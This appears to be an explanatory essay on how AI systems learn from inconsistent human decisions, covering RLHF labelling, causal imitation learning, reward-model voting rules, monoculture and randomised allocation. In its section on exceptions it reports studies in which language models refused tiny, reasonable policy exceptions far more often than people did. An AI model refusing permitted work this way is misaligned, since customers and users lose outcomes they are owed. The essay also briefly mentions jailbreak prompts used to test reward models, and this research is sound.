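| Mistral-7B | 8.0% | 58.7% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. GPT-4o's low score means little because GPT-4o also decided what the principles favoured, so the score mostly measured its agreement with itself. Llama-3 did worse than chance on one dataset, which may reflect how a small model handled the question more than it reflects the model's values.

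Buyl and colleagues measure *principle supremacy*, which is how often the labeller sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. If labellers choose the less harmful answer in 70 of 100 pairs where "avoid harm" conflicts with "be helpful", the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 70%. They then combine these results into one *priority* score for each principle, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. If one principle scores one point higher than another, labellers are expected to side with it in about 73% of the conflicts between them.

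HH-RLHF's labellers gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won every time. But the analysis treats all the labellers as one person, so a supremacy of 70% for a principle could mean that every labeller wavers or that seven in ten always side with it. The late returns in the invented shop were ambiguous in the same way.

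*Discretion discrepancy* is the percentage of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, and unrelated ones score about 50%. Compared with the human labellers of HH-RLHF, GPT-4o scored 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-V3 53%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same models scored between 16% and 25%, so how well a model matched people's priorities depended a good deal on the dataset.

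### When the list is missing a principle

Buyl and colleagues conclude that people often use their discretion arbitrarily. That follows only if the list contains every principle a labeller could properly apply. Suppose the invented shop's policy names two aims, protecting revenue and discouraging late returns. Both favour refusing a late refund. A clerk who grants one because the customer was recently widowed goes against every principle on the list, and so does a clerk who grants one through inattention. If the shop added compassion to the list, the principles would conflict in the widowed customer's case, and the clerk who granted that refund would have been using discretion.

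The results for PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that this matters in practice. People judging helpfulness were told to consider only quality, clarity and relevance. The borrowed list includes "be helpful" but doesn't mention clarity, and most of its principles concern harm, fairness or rights. A labeller who followed the instructions and picked the clearer answer could therefore look arbitrary. Arbitrariness was 20.0% for helpfulness labels and 14.0% for safety labels, which the list covers much better. The gap is too large to be chance, though helpfulness may also be harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion, since length and formatting, which are not on the list, were among the most common causes of disagreement.

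"Consensus" can also mean that one principle slightly favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither answer. GPT-4o's judgement on that one principle may be wrong, and Buyl and colleagues admit that deciding whether an answer fits a principle such as "reject cruelty" can take discretion.

However, the share of careless choices in HH-RLHF could also be higher than 28.9%, because labellers who choose at random agree with the consensus half the time, and the measure doesn't count those choices. If random choices were the only reason for going against a consensus, about 58% of all choices in those pairs would be random.

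A researcher could look for a principle that explains the odd choices, but one invented to fit them will always fit them, so it also needs to predict something new. If labellers value brevity, for example, they should go against the consensus more often when it favours the longer answer. Careless slips should be about equally common whichever answer the consensus favours. The researcher would have to check this on pairs that weren't used to come up with the idea, and could then ask the labellers whether brevity was their reason.

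Even a principle that passed this test might not belong on the list. If labellers consistently preferred answers that flattered their own political party, the developer would still have to decide whether to include that preference.

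## What does an AI system learn from decisions whose reasons it cannot see?

A developer can train an AI system on past decisions without knowing the reasons behind them. The simplest way is *imitation learning*, in which the system learns to act as the people in the records acted. This works well if the system gets all the information the people used, but if they knew more, it can copy them as closely as the data allow and still do far worse than they did.

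### A car that can't hear horns

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a driver in traffic. Suppose there may be a car in front, a car behind and a car at the side, each with a 50% chance, and the driver should brake when the number of cars is odd. The other drivers happen to honk in exactly those cases, so a driver who brakes at every honk is always right. (The rule is artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

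A self-driving car that learns from video can't hear the horns. With cameras on all sides it can still count the cars, and the recordings will show that people brake when the number is odd, so it can do as well as they do. Without a side camera, it faces this problem:

| Car in front | Car behind | Right action if the side is empty | Right action if a car is at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Don't brake | Brake |
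| No | Yes | Brake | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | Brake | Don't brake |
| Yes | Yes | Don't brake | Brake |

The side is equally likely to be empty or occupied, so any rule that uses only the front and rear views is right half the time. The human driver scores 1 and the best possible copy scores 0.5. In the recordings, people would seem to brake at random, although they never made a mistake.

The system needs different data, such as a side view or a microphone. More footage of the same kind would only show more precisely that people brake 50% of the time. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example with the same drop from 1 to 0.5, based on drone footage of a highway, where the camera can't see the tail lights of the car ahead.

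### When copying is safe

Missing information doesn't always spoil imitation. Kumor and colleagues give a test that uses a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. For a single decision, a system can match people's results by copying the choices they made given some set of recorded facts, provided nothing else that influenced those choices also affects the outcome by another route. The car with all its cameras passes because the three views determine whether anyone honks. Without the side camera it fails, because the unseen car affects both whether the driver brakes and whether braking is right.

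In the invented shop, suppose the clerks granted late returns only to customers who had phoned, and those were the customers who deserved a refund. A system that matched the log by granting 60% of requests at random would be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while the clerks were always right. But if the clerks' decisions depended on their moods, which had no bearing on who deserved a refund, the same system would do as well as they did on average.

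Someone who understands the task has to draw the diagram, so nobody can run this test on the records alone. Failing the test means that no method can guarantee success in every situation that fits the diagram, though a copy may still do well in some of them.

When a task has several decisions, Kumor and colleagues check them from last to first. An early decision that the system copies badly may do no harm if a later one makes up for it. For example, if one clerk sorts insurance claims by how worried the caller sounds, and a second clerk then decides every claim from the documents alone, poor sorting needn't affect who gets paid.

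Extra columns in the data can make imitation worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested this with simulated robots, some of which had to cross a maze in changing wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learning system had only a compass that the wind disturbed. In the demonstrations, the compass readings correlated with the expert's turns, so ordinary imitation methods relied on them, and the robot turned into walls when the wind changed. Those methods almost never succeeded. The best methods that left out such misleading readings reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, even though they also lacked the robot's true direction. The researchers had built the tasks and knew which readings were misleading, but a company with an old database may not know which of its columns are.

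### Causes that nobody saw

Some causes of a recorded action are unknown even to the person who took it. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) use the example of airline tickets in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. Staff set a profit margin knowing about holidays and local events, which aren't in the data. The final price also depends on operating costs, which the staff don't yet know when they set the margin.

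A system that learns from these prices should try to work out the season, because the staff acted on it. It should ignore the swings in costs, which were no part of their decision. In symbols, the recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert saw and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is what nobody saw.

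Shao and colleagues' method uses older records. A season lasts for a while, so past prices give clues about the current season. Costs from long enough ago are unrelated to today's costs, so if old records help predict today's price, it must be through the staff's policy. In a simulation of ticket pricing, this method came closest to the expert. Plain imitation did about as badly as random pricing, and a method that removed the cost swings but ignored the season fell in between.

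The advantage almost disappeared when a cost swing lasted 20 time steps, because records from before the swing contained little information about the current season. The method also assumes that hidden costs simply add to the price, and that someone knows roughly how long a swing lasts, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for some fields, particularly healthcare, where hidden causes typically have more complicated effects.

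### Finding out by acting

A system that can act and watch what happens may discover the missing fact. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The system doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal of "right" or "wrong" that is sometimes false. It could find the correct lever by trying them all.

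In some versions of the game, systems trained only on recordings pulled one lever at random and then kept pulling it. They were right one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. In the recordings, the expert's last pull is excellent evidence of which lever is correct. The system treats its own last pull as equally good evidence, even though that pull was a guess. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*, and cite earlier work on self-driving cars that kept repeating their last steering or braking action. Systems that practised the game during training avoided the problem and matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

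This only works if the hidden fact stays the same for long enough and early mistakes can be corrected. A shop may learn from a customer's angry reply that he had phoned, and still have time to reverse its refusal. But it can't learn from that reply whether the next customer phoned.

### One score for everybody

Chatbot developers have a similar problem with people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for turning scores into choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

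$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the score of answer $a$. Each answer has one score, whoever is judging it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when the judges want different things. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but the scoring model doesn't receive. This is broader than the meaning used so far, because it includes who the labeller was and even random slips. The shop's fixed habits, coin tosses and phone calls would all count.

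They proved that standard training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This rule can favour one option even when most people prefer another. Suppose 100 labellers compare three replies that a shop's chatbot could give to a late return. Sixty rank a refund first, store credit second and refusal last. The other 40 rank store credit first, refusal second and a refund last.

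| Reply | Beats refund | Beats credit | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Store credit | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Store credit gets the highest score, although only 40% of the labellers prefer it to a refund. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict that 58% would choose it.

Store credit may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer didn't choose this voting rule and may not know it is in use. The rule also has odd side effects. The refund would have won if the labellers had never seen the option of refusing, or if the 60 who wanted refunds had falsely ranked store credit last.

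*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey of voting theory and AI, traces the underlying mathematics to Zermelo. It adds that the match with Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a scoring model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. Real systems have neither, so the match is approximate.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer an answer. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while the few who need a grant would benefit greatly from hearing about one. The chatbot follows the majority's mild preference and mentions grants less often. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover which answer is best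 on average, because a comparison shows only which answer someone preferred. Standard training does rank answers correctly if hidden context disturbs every answer's value in the same random way, but it failed to do so in the grants example.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and predicts people's choices with

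$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They mixed the two parts without indicating to the model which was which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the mixture, which showed that the model was missing information relevant to the labellers' choices.

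The next test used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary scoring model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Learning a spread of possible scores for each answer alone raised this to around 31%. Ranking answers by a very pessimistic estimate, close to the bottom of that spread, cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of the two versions. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

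But a spread doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose a chatbot gives two replies in a row, and each pleases half of the users. The same half might be unhappy both times, or every user might like one of the two replies. The spreads are identical in both cases, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They instead learn a set of scoring models, aiming to include one that suits each group, and don't need to know who belongs to which group. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new user's values from a few of that user's choices.

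*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests replacing Borda count with a voting rule that can choose at random among answers when there is no clear winner. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) is more favorable to Borda count and proves a limit on how far the Borda winner can fall short of the best average result, provided that people waver between answers they value about equally. This wavering is informative because someone who picks one answer 95% of the time probably cares more about the difference than someone who picks it 55% of the time.

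None of these methods can use ordinary comparisons to determine why people disagreed. As with the shop's log, an even split could come from guesswork or from lasting differences between people. It could also come from a form that makes people choose when they have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous either/or choices can't separate these cases, however many the developer collects. Asking the same labeller twice, as in a noise audit, reveals lasting disagreement, and adding a "no preference" button reveals which choices would otherwise be forced.

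### Flour for $10.01

Another approach is to collect people's reasons along with their decisions. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested this on cases where following a policy to the letter seems unreasonable. They first reported the experiments in 2025 and have since added newer models.

In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. The study used ten such scenarios, each with six versions that broke the policy to different degrees. The researchers showed 303 people in the United States one randomly chosen version of each scenario and asked for a yes-or-no decision and an explanation. They put the same questions to 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

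When the flour was priced at $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it. The models nearly always refused exceptions, even tiny ones. People took the size of the exception into account. Most (59.6%) would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused to go 15 miles outside it. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, and Google's models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

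Telling the models to use an ethical theory made little difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to consider the consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, on the grounds that the friend might feel disrespected. Asking a smaller model to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rates and people's only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training on people's answers worked better. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

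| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on explained answers helped much more than training it on bare ones, even though it had only 50 explained answers per scenario, compared with 303 bare ones. An explanation such as "It's only a penny more" identifies the fact that mattered, which a plain "yes" omits. But for Gemini, bare answers worked slightly better, so the common summary that models need explanations fits only GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison is also inexact, because OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data and the two versions covered slightly different scenarios.

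The gap is also a limited measure of judgment, because a model that refused a random 40.4% of the nearby pizza orders would match people perfectly. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the trained models' answers, each model generally gave the same answer every time to a given version. A matching refusal rate can't show whether that answer is right.

The people were not necessarily right, either. They were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a pizza chain might well want its staff to keep to the delivery area. Strictness looks better in a case from *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant, while GPT-4o followed precedent. Tests on many other models gave largely the same result.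 Law students had also followed precedent more closely than the judges did, so GPT-4o's strictness could be a sign of accuracy or of inexperience.

Newer models still often read rules literally, but they vary a lot. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models judge customer-support conversations in which the client only hinted at facts that would justify an exception. The models followed the literal reading in 43% to 92% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 nano did so about 90% of the time and two Gemini models about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so more often when the rules were in Korean (78%) than in English (65%).

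In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models usually applied a rule more leniently when it appeared among many others than when it appeared alone. The flour and pizza scenarios each had a single policy, so they may overstate how rigid an agent would be with a company's full rulebook.

### When inconsistency helps

If past decision-makers had all followed the same rule perfectly, their records would never show what happens when someone departs from it. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that noise in their decisions can therefore help an algorithm correct their biases.

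Suppose a recruiter prefers applicants from well-known universities, 50% of whom pass the company's test. Applicants from other universities would pass 70% of the time, but the recruiter never invites them, so the company has no test results for them. Now suppose the recruiter's mood varies, and 100 of 1,000 invitations go to the other group as a result. About 70 of them pass, compared with 450 of the 900 from well-known universities. An algorithm that predicts test results would learn to favour the group that the recruiter usually rejected.

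This works only if the algorithm learns from the results. If it learned to copy the invitations instead, it would reproduce the recruiter's preference. In Cowgill's mathematical model, a little noise is enough to correct a very damaging bias, but smaller biases need more noise, and removing bias completely requires conditions that real data are unlikely to meet. Decisions by very consistent experts may therefore make worse training data than decisions by less consistent people.

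Swamy and colleagues found something similar with the levers. Systems that had learned only from recordings succeeded in more versions of the game when the expert made more mistakes. Those recordings showed what to do after a wrong pull, which a perfect expert would never demonstrate.

But noise is a poor way to experiment. It harmed the applicants whom the recruiter turned away on a whim, and Cowgill notes that a deliberate experiment would yield more information from the same number of decisions. The algorithm also depends on the odd decisions being real noise. If the recruiter had invited those 100 applicants because each had an impressive reference that nobody recorded, their 70% pass rate would be weak evidence about other applicants from the same universities.

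## Which action should an AI agent take when past practice was split?

Suppose a customer brings shoes back five days late, and an agent that has learned from split records must decide what to do without asking anyone. It could take the most common past action, choose at random in proportion to past practice, copy the best past decision-makers, judge the case afresh on its merits, or take the most cautious action. The right policy depends partly on why the clerks differed, which the agent usually doesn't know.

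### Always grant, or grant six times in ten?

The shop's clerks granted 60 of the 100 late refund requests in the log. An agent that always takes the most common action grants every request, so it matches a randomly chosen past decision 60% of the time. An agent that samples grants each request with 60% probability, so it matches only 52% of the time. But sampling keeps the total close to the clerks' 60 refunds per 100 requests, while always granting raises it to 100.

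If the phone calls explain the split, the 60 callers deserved refunds and the other 40 customers didn't. For every 100 requests, an agent that can't see the calls would make these mistakes on average:

| Policy | Wrongly granted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always grant | 40 | 0 |
| Sample 60/40 | 24 | 24 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 60 |

Always granting makes the fewest mistakes, but it may not cost the least. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50 and a wrong refusal costs it $20 in lost custom. Always granting then costs 40 × $50 = $2,000, always refusing costs 60 × $20 = $1,200, and sampling costs 24 × $50 + 24 × $20 = $1,680. Because sampling is a mixture of the two fixed actions, it can never cost less than the better one, but it avoids the worst result if nobody knows what the mistakes cost.

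If the split was a coin toss, the 100 requests really were alike. If they also had one right answer, an agent that always grants gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. An agent that samples, granting 60 and refusing 40, gets 40 wrong if granting was right and 60 wrong if refusing was. Sampling also keeps the decisions noisy, because a random number generator varies them as the clerks' moods did.

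Under fixed habits, the policy allows either answer, so neither agent breaks a rule. Always granting at least treats late customers alike. Sampling stays near the old budget, but customers can exploit it by asking again. If the agent draws afresh each time, a customer who will try once more if refused has an 84% chance of a refund over the two attempts. To prevent this, the shop would have to make one draw per request and keep the result.

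When the split is nearly even, a few past decisions can determine which action the majority supports. If the log held 51 grants and 49 refusals, refusing two of the granted requests would have reversed the rule for every future customer.

### Copying the best, starting afresh and playing safe

To copy its best clerks rather than the average one, the shop would need to know who they were and what they were good at. In the phone-call version of the shop, every clerk follows the same rule, so there is nobody better to copy. Even where clerks differ in skill, the data may not show what the better ones do differently. The better bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have relied on things outside the recorded facts, which an agent trained on their records would probably miss.

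An agent that judges afresh would read the returns policy and the customer's request, and largely ignore the log. This is attractive when the agent can see more about the new case than anyone recorded about the old ones. If the customer's email says that the courier was late, the agent knows what earlier clerks heard by phone. Without such emails, an agent that enforced the 30-day limit would refuse all 100 customers, including the 60 who deserved refunds. The refusal of some language models to pay an extra cent for flour suggests that at least some models might enforce the limit this strictly.

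Judging each case afresh is also hard to test in advance. Razeghi points out that when principles leave a case open, a model might ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something limited. How often it does each depends on the responses it generates itself, so a shop that tests its agent by having it compare pairs of old replies may learn little about how often it will refuse customers.

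The cautious action is often the one the shop can undo, and a refusal is easier to reverse than a refund is to recover. Suppose the agent refuses all 100 requests but explains how to contest the decision, and 45 of the 60 callers contest it and get their money. If nobody else contests, that leaves 15 lasting mistakes, compared with 40 from always granting. This policy works best for people who complain, and the 15 who didn't might have been busy, unsure of the language, or under the impression that a computer's answer was final.

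In other settings it isn't clear which action is cautious. An innocent defendant who is jailed can lose a job, and releasing a defendant can lead to another crime. Neither harm is easy to undo, so someone has to decide which matters more before the agent can choose the cautious action.

For late returns, always taking the most common past action is defensible if the shop is content with either answer and has no reason to suspect that facts are missing. If it does suspect this, how bad each mistake would be and how likely it is to be corrected are better guides than the 60–40 split.

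### Statistical precedent

Courts could use majority practice more cautiously. Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, proposes that US federal appeal courts train a model on their past decisions to predict how their judges as a whole would decide each new case. Normally, a panel of three judges decides whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision. The Ninth Circuit's judges can form more than 3,000 panels, so the panel that hears a case may not be representative of the court.

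Looking up similar cases by hand doesn't work well. Copus imagines a judge whose narrow search finds six similar cases, of which the court reversed four. A broader search finds 231, of which the court reversed 21. Six cases are too few to trust, but many of the 231 may differ in important ways. Machine learning can search for the best compromise between narrow and broad comparisons by testing which combinations of facts predict decisions outside its training data.

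The model estimates the share of possible panels that would reverse the lower court. Copus defines a decision's *degree of error* as the share of panels that would disagree with it after careful study. If a panel reverses a case that only 10% of panels would reverse, its decision has a 90% degree of error. An estimate near 50% suggests that the law is unclear. Copus wants judges to publish a full opinion in such cases, so that later courts have a precedent to follow.

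Copus trained a model on 16,357 of the Ninth Circuit's civil decisions from 1996 to 2010 and tested it on 1,890 from the next two years. The model used facts such as the subject of the case, the lower-court judge and whether each side had a lawyer, but not the legal arguments. Where the estimated degree of error was above 70%, a judge on the panel had dissented in 29% of cases, compared with about 17% of published decisions overall. So the model could find decisions that judges were more likely to dispute.

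Copus wants courts to use these estimates to choose which decisions to re-examine, not to decide who wins. If courts decided cases by them, litigants could try to manipulate the estimates, for example by hiring the kind of law firm that tends to win.

Past neglect is a bigger problem. Suppose 75% of panels would reverse a certain kind of case if they read it carefully, but a fifth of those panels miss the mistake and affirm. The recorded reversal rate will then be 60%. Copus worries particularly about people without lawyers, because judges may have stopped looking for good arguments in their appeals. A model trained on those decisions would rate few such appeals as worth the court's attention. As a check, Copus suggests giving a random sample of cases extra scrutiny.

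In the first version of the Ninth Circuit model, most estimates of the chance of reversal were around 30 to 40%, and none was above 61%. An agent that simply took the likelier action would have affirmed nearly every case, almost ending successful appeals, although the real panels reversed a substantial share.

### How many opinions are in the log?

Copus's main reason for trusting the court's collective view is that many judges together are more likely to be right than one panel. This draws on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

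The independence assumption does much of the work. Suppose granting and refusing late returns are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and each independent opinion has a 60% chance of being right. If the log contains 100 independent opinions, a 60–40 split favours granting by odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{60-40} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ to } 1$$

If each clerk follows a fixed habit, though, the same log contains only ten independent opinions, each repeated ten times. Six clerks favour granting and four favour refusing, so the odds fall to (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to 1. The log would also look the same if the six lenient clerks had all learned the job from one supervisor and the four strict ones from another, but it would then contain only two independent opinions, and the odds would be even.

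People often share mistakes for less obvious reasons. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Asking more managers with the same prejudice makes the majority look more convincing without making it more accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some theorems with different assumptions imply that even very large groups remain fallible.

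There may also be no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* explains that these theorems assume one alternative is objectively correct. If the shop's policy permits either answer, the majority shows what most clerks preferred. That may be a reasonable basis for a new rule, but it isn't evidence that the minority was mistaken.

### The same answer everywhere

In the shop with fixed habits, a customer refused by one strict clerk can try another desk, and six of the other nine clerks would grant the refund. If the shop replaces all ten clerks with copies of one strict agent, the customer gets the same refusal at every desk.

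*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) argues that an isolated arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it affects. It raises concern about the same arbitrary rule being applied across a whole sector. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses one fixed system with the same criteria, so each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere.

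*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real use. It covers about 4.2 million job applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't, based on their gameplay. Employers typically rejected people without a recommendation. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

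Some of this agreement could be justified, since a person may be badly suited to all ten jobs. But when Bommasani and colleagues simulated every applicant applying for every position, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. They also found that decisions in an earlier study, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, closely matched what would be expected if employers chose independently. That comparison is imperfect, because the earlier applications were invented and probably varied less than real ones.

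The vendor may have prolonged the effects of bad luck by reusing each person's game results for any new application within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could carry that result from one employer to the next. With separate human interviews, a bad day would normally affect only one of them.

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job. Monoculture, where all the firms use the same algorithm, changes which ten miss out but not the number, because a firm whose top candidate has taken another job will move down its list.

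This reply is strong when the number of jobs is fixed, but it doesn't help much with late returns. The shop can refund everyone or no one, and refusing one customer doesn't free up a refund for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, people have a better chance with several different algorithms. They object that this would require extra jobs, which is a reasonable objection for hiring but not for refunds or asylum.

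A shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one firm than the firm's own method. Several independent assessments together contain more information than one good assessment that everyone reuses. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single system could average many independent assessments. In their hiring simulations, such a system did best, firms with separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. However, independent assessments cost money to produce, and ten copies of the same language model wouldn't provide them.

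Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. If the first few recruiters happen to skip a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and never discover its mistake. An agent that refuses every late return would likewise lose the evidence that inconsistent clerks produce by accident when they accept some. However, a single rule is easier to inspect, and the shop can correct it everywhere at once.

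### Giving more people a chance

Some researchers would replace accidental variation with a deliberate lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a *claim* to a good, meaning that fairness requires us to consider their need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, tossing a coin respects both claims. Broome thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim should still get a chance. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving the transplant and the other 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, because of a difference that may be smaller than the error in the prediction.

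Broome's solution is a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could produce a very unfair result when one claim is far stronger than the other. If the survival chances were 99% and 1%, few people would want to draw lots.

Jain and colleagues therefore also consider a partial lottery. If 400 people apply for 100 places, the top 50 get places outright and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50. In one of their simulations, this lowered the expected benefit by 2% but cut the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by more than 20%, when there were at least three decision-makers.

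Hedden and Raghavan are unconvinced by the argument from fairness. They say Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries, and that fairness may simply require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, adding randomness doesn't always help. If two candidates should ideally have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the stronger one the job for certain is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

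Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already use partial lotteries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that supporters expect these lotteries to reduce arbitrariness near the funding line and encourage riskier research. But in some existing designs, a tiny change to one review can turn a guaranteed result into a random draw among all applicants, which brings back the arbitrariness the lottery was supposed to remove.

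These arguments give little support to an agent that samples from the shop's log. The odds in a fair lottery reflect the strength of people's claims, while the log's 60–40 split reflects what the clerks happened to do. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery because social biases often make its bad results fall on the same groups. An agent that copied the proportions separately for each type of customer could preserve those biases exactly.

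Jain and colleagues also limit their proposal to scarce goods. They rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court has to assess each defendant separately rather than compare defendants. Refunds usually aren't scarce. If the shop could afford only 60 late refunds a month and had 100 equally good requests, a draw would be fair. Otherwise, a customer who deserves a refund should get one, rather than a 60% chance of one.

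### Does the clerks' discretion pass to the agent?

The agent may not have the authority to make a choice, even a sensible one. The shop let its clerks decide about late returns, but it may never have considered whether to let software decide too.

The simplest argument for letting the agent choose is that the shop already accepts both answers. A new clerk can choose between them on the first day, with no record of good judgment, and a customer who receives a permitted answer has no obvious reason to care who chose it. The shop remains responsible for the agent, as it does for its staff. It may find the agent easier to supervise, because it can store what the agent read and test the agent on thousands of invented requests. If the shop forbids the agent to choose, someone still has to pick a fixed answer for it.

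However, organisations often give discretion to particular people for reasons that don't apply to software. A judge has training, hears the parties, signs the decision and may have to defend it. Copus justifies deferring to federal appeal judges partly on the grounds that the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Nobody has nominated or confirmed a model that predicts their votes, however accurate it is. Razeghi notes that legal systems accept discretion only when it is structured, reviewable and justified. An agent can write a reason for every decision, but that reason may not be what caused the decision, and the agent has no career or reputation to lose if the reason is false.

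Tolerating several answers also doesn't mean approving each of them as a general rule. The manager put up with four strict clerks out of ten, perhaps because most late customers still got refunds, but might not accept strict treatment for everybody. If an agent at every desk refuses late returns, refusal in effect becomes the shop's policy, whereas one clerk's refusal settles a single case. The manager may not have approved of the range at all, since the split might have lasted for years because nobody had looked at the log.

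The argument for giving the agent the clerks' discretion is therefore weak when it rests only on what the clerks did without being stopped. It is much stronger if the manager knows about the split and explicitly allows the agent to grant returns up to, say, a week late. A shop can do this with one sentence in its returns policy. An asylum court can't do it so easily, because if the law gives the decision to a judge, disagreement among judges doesn't authorise anyone else to decide. A court administrator who installed an agent would be changing who holds the power as well as how it is used.

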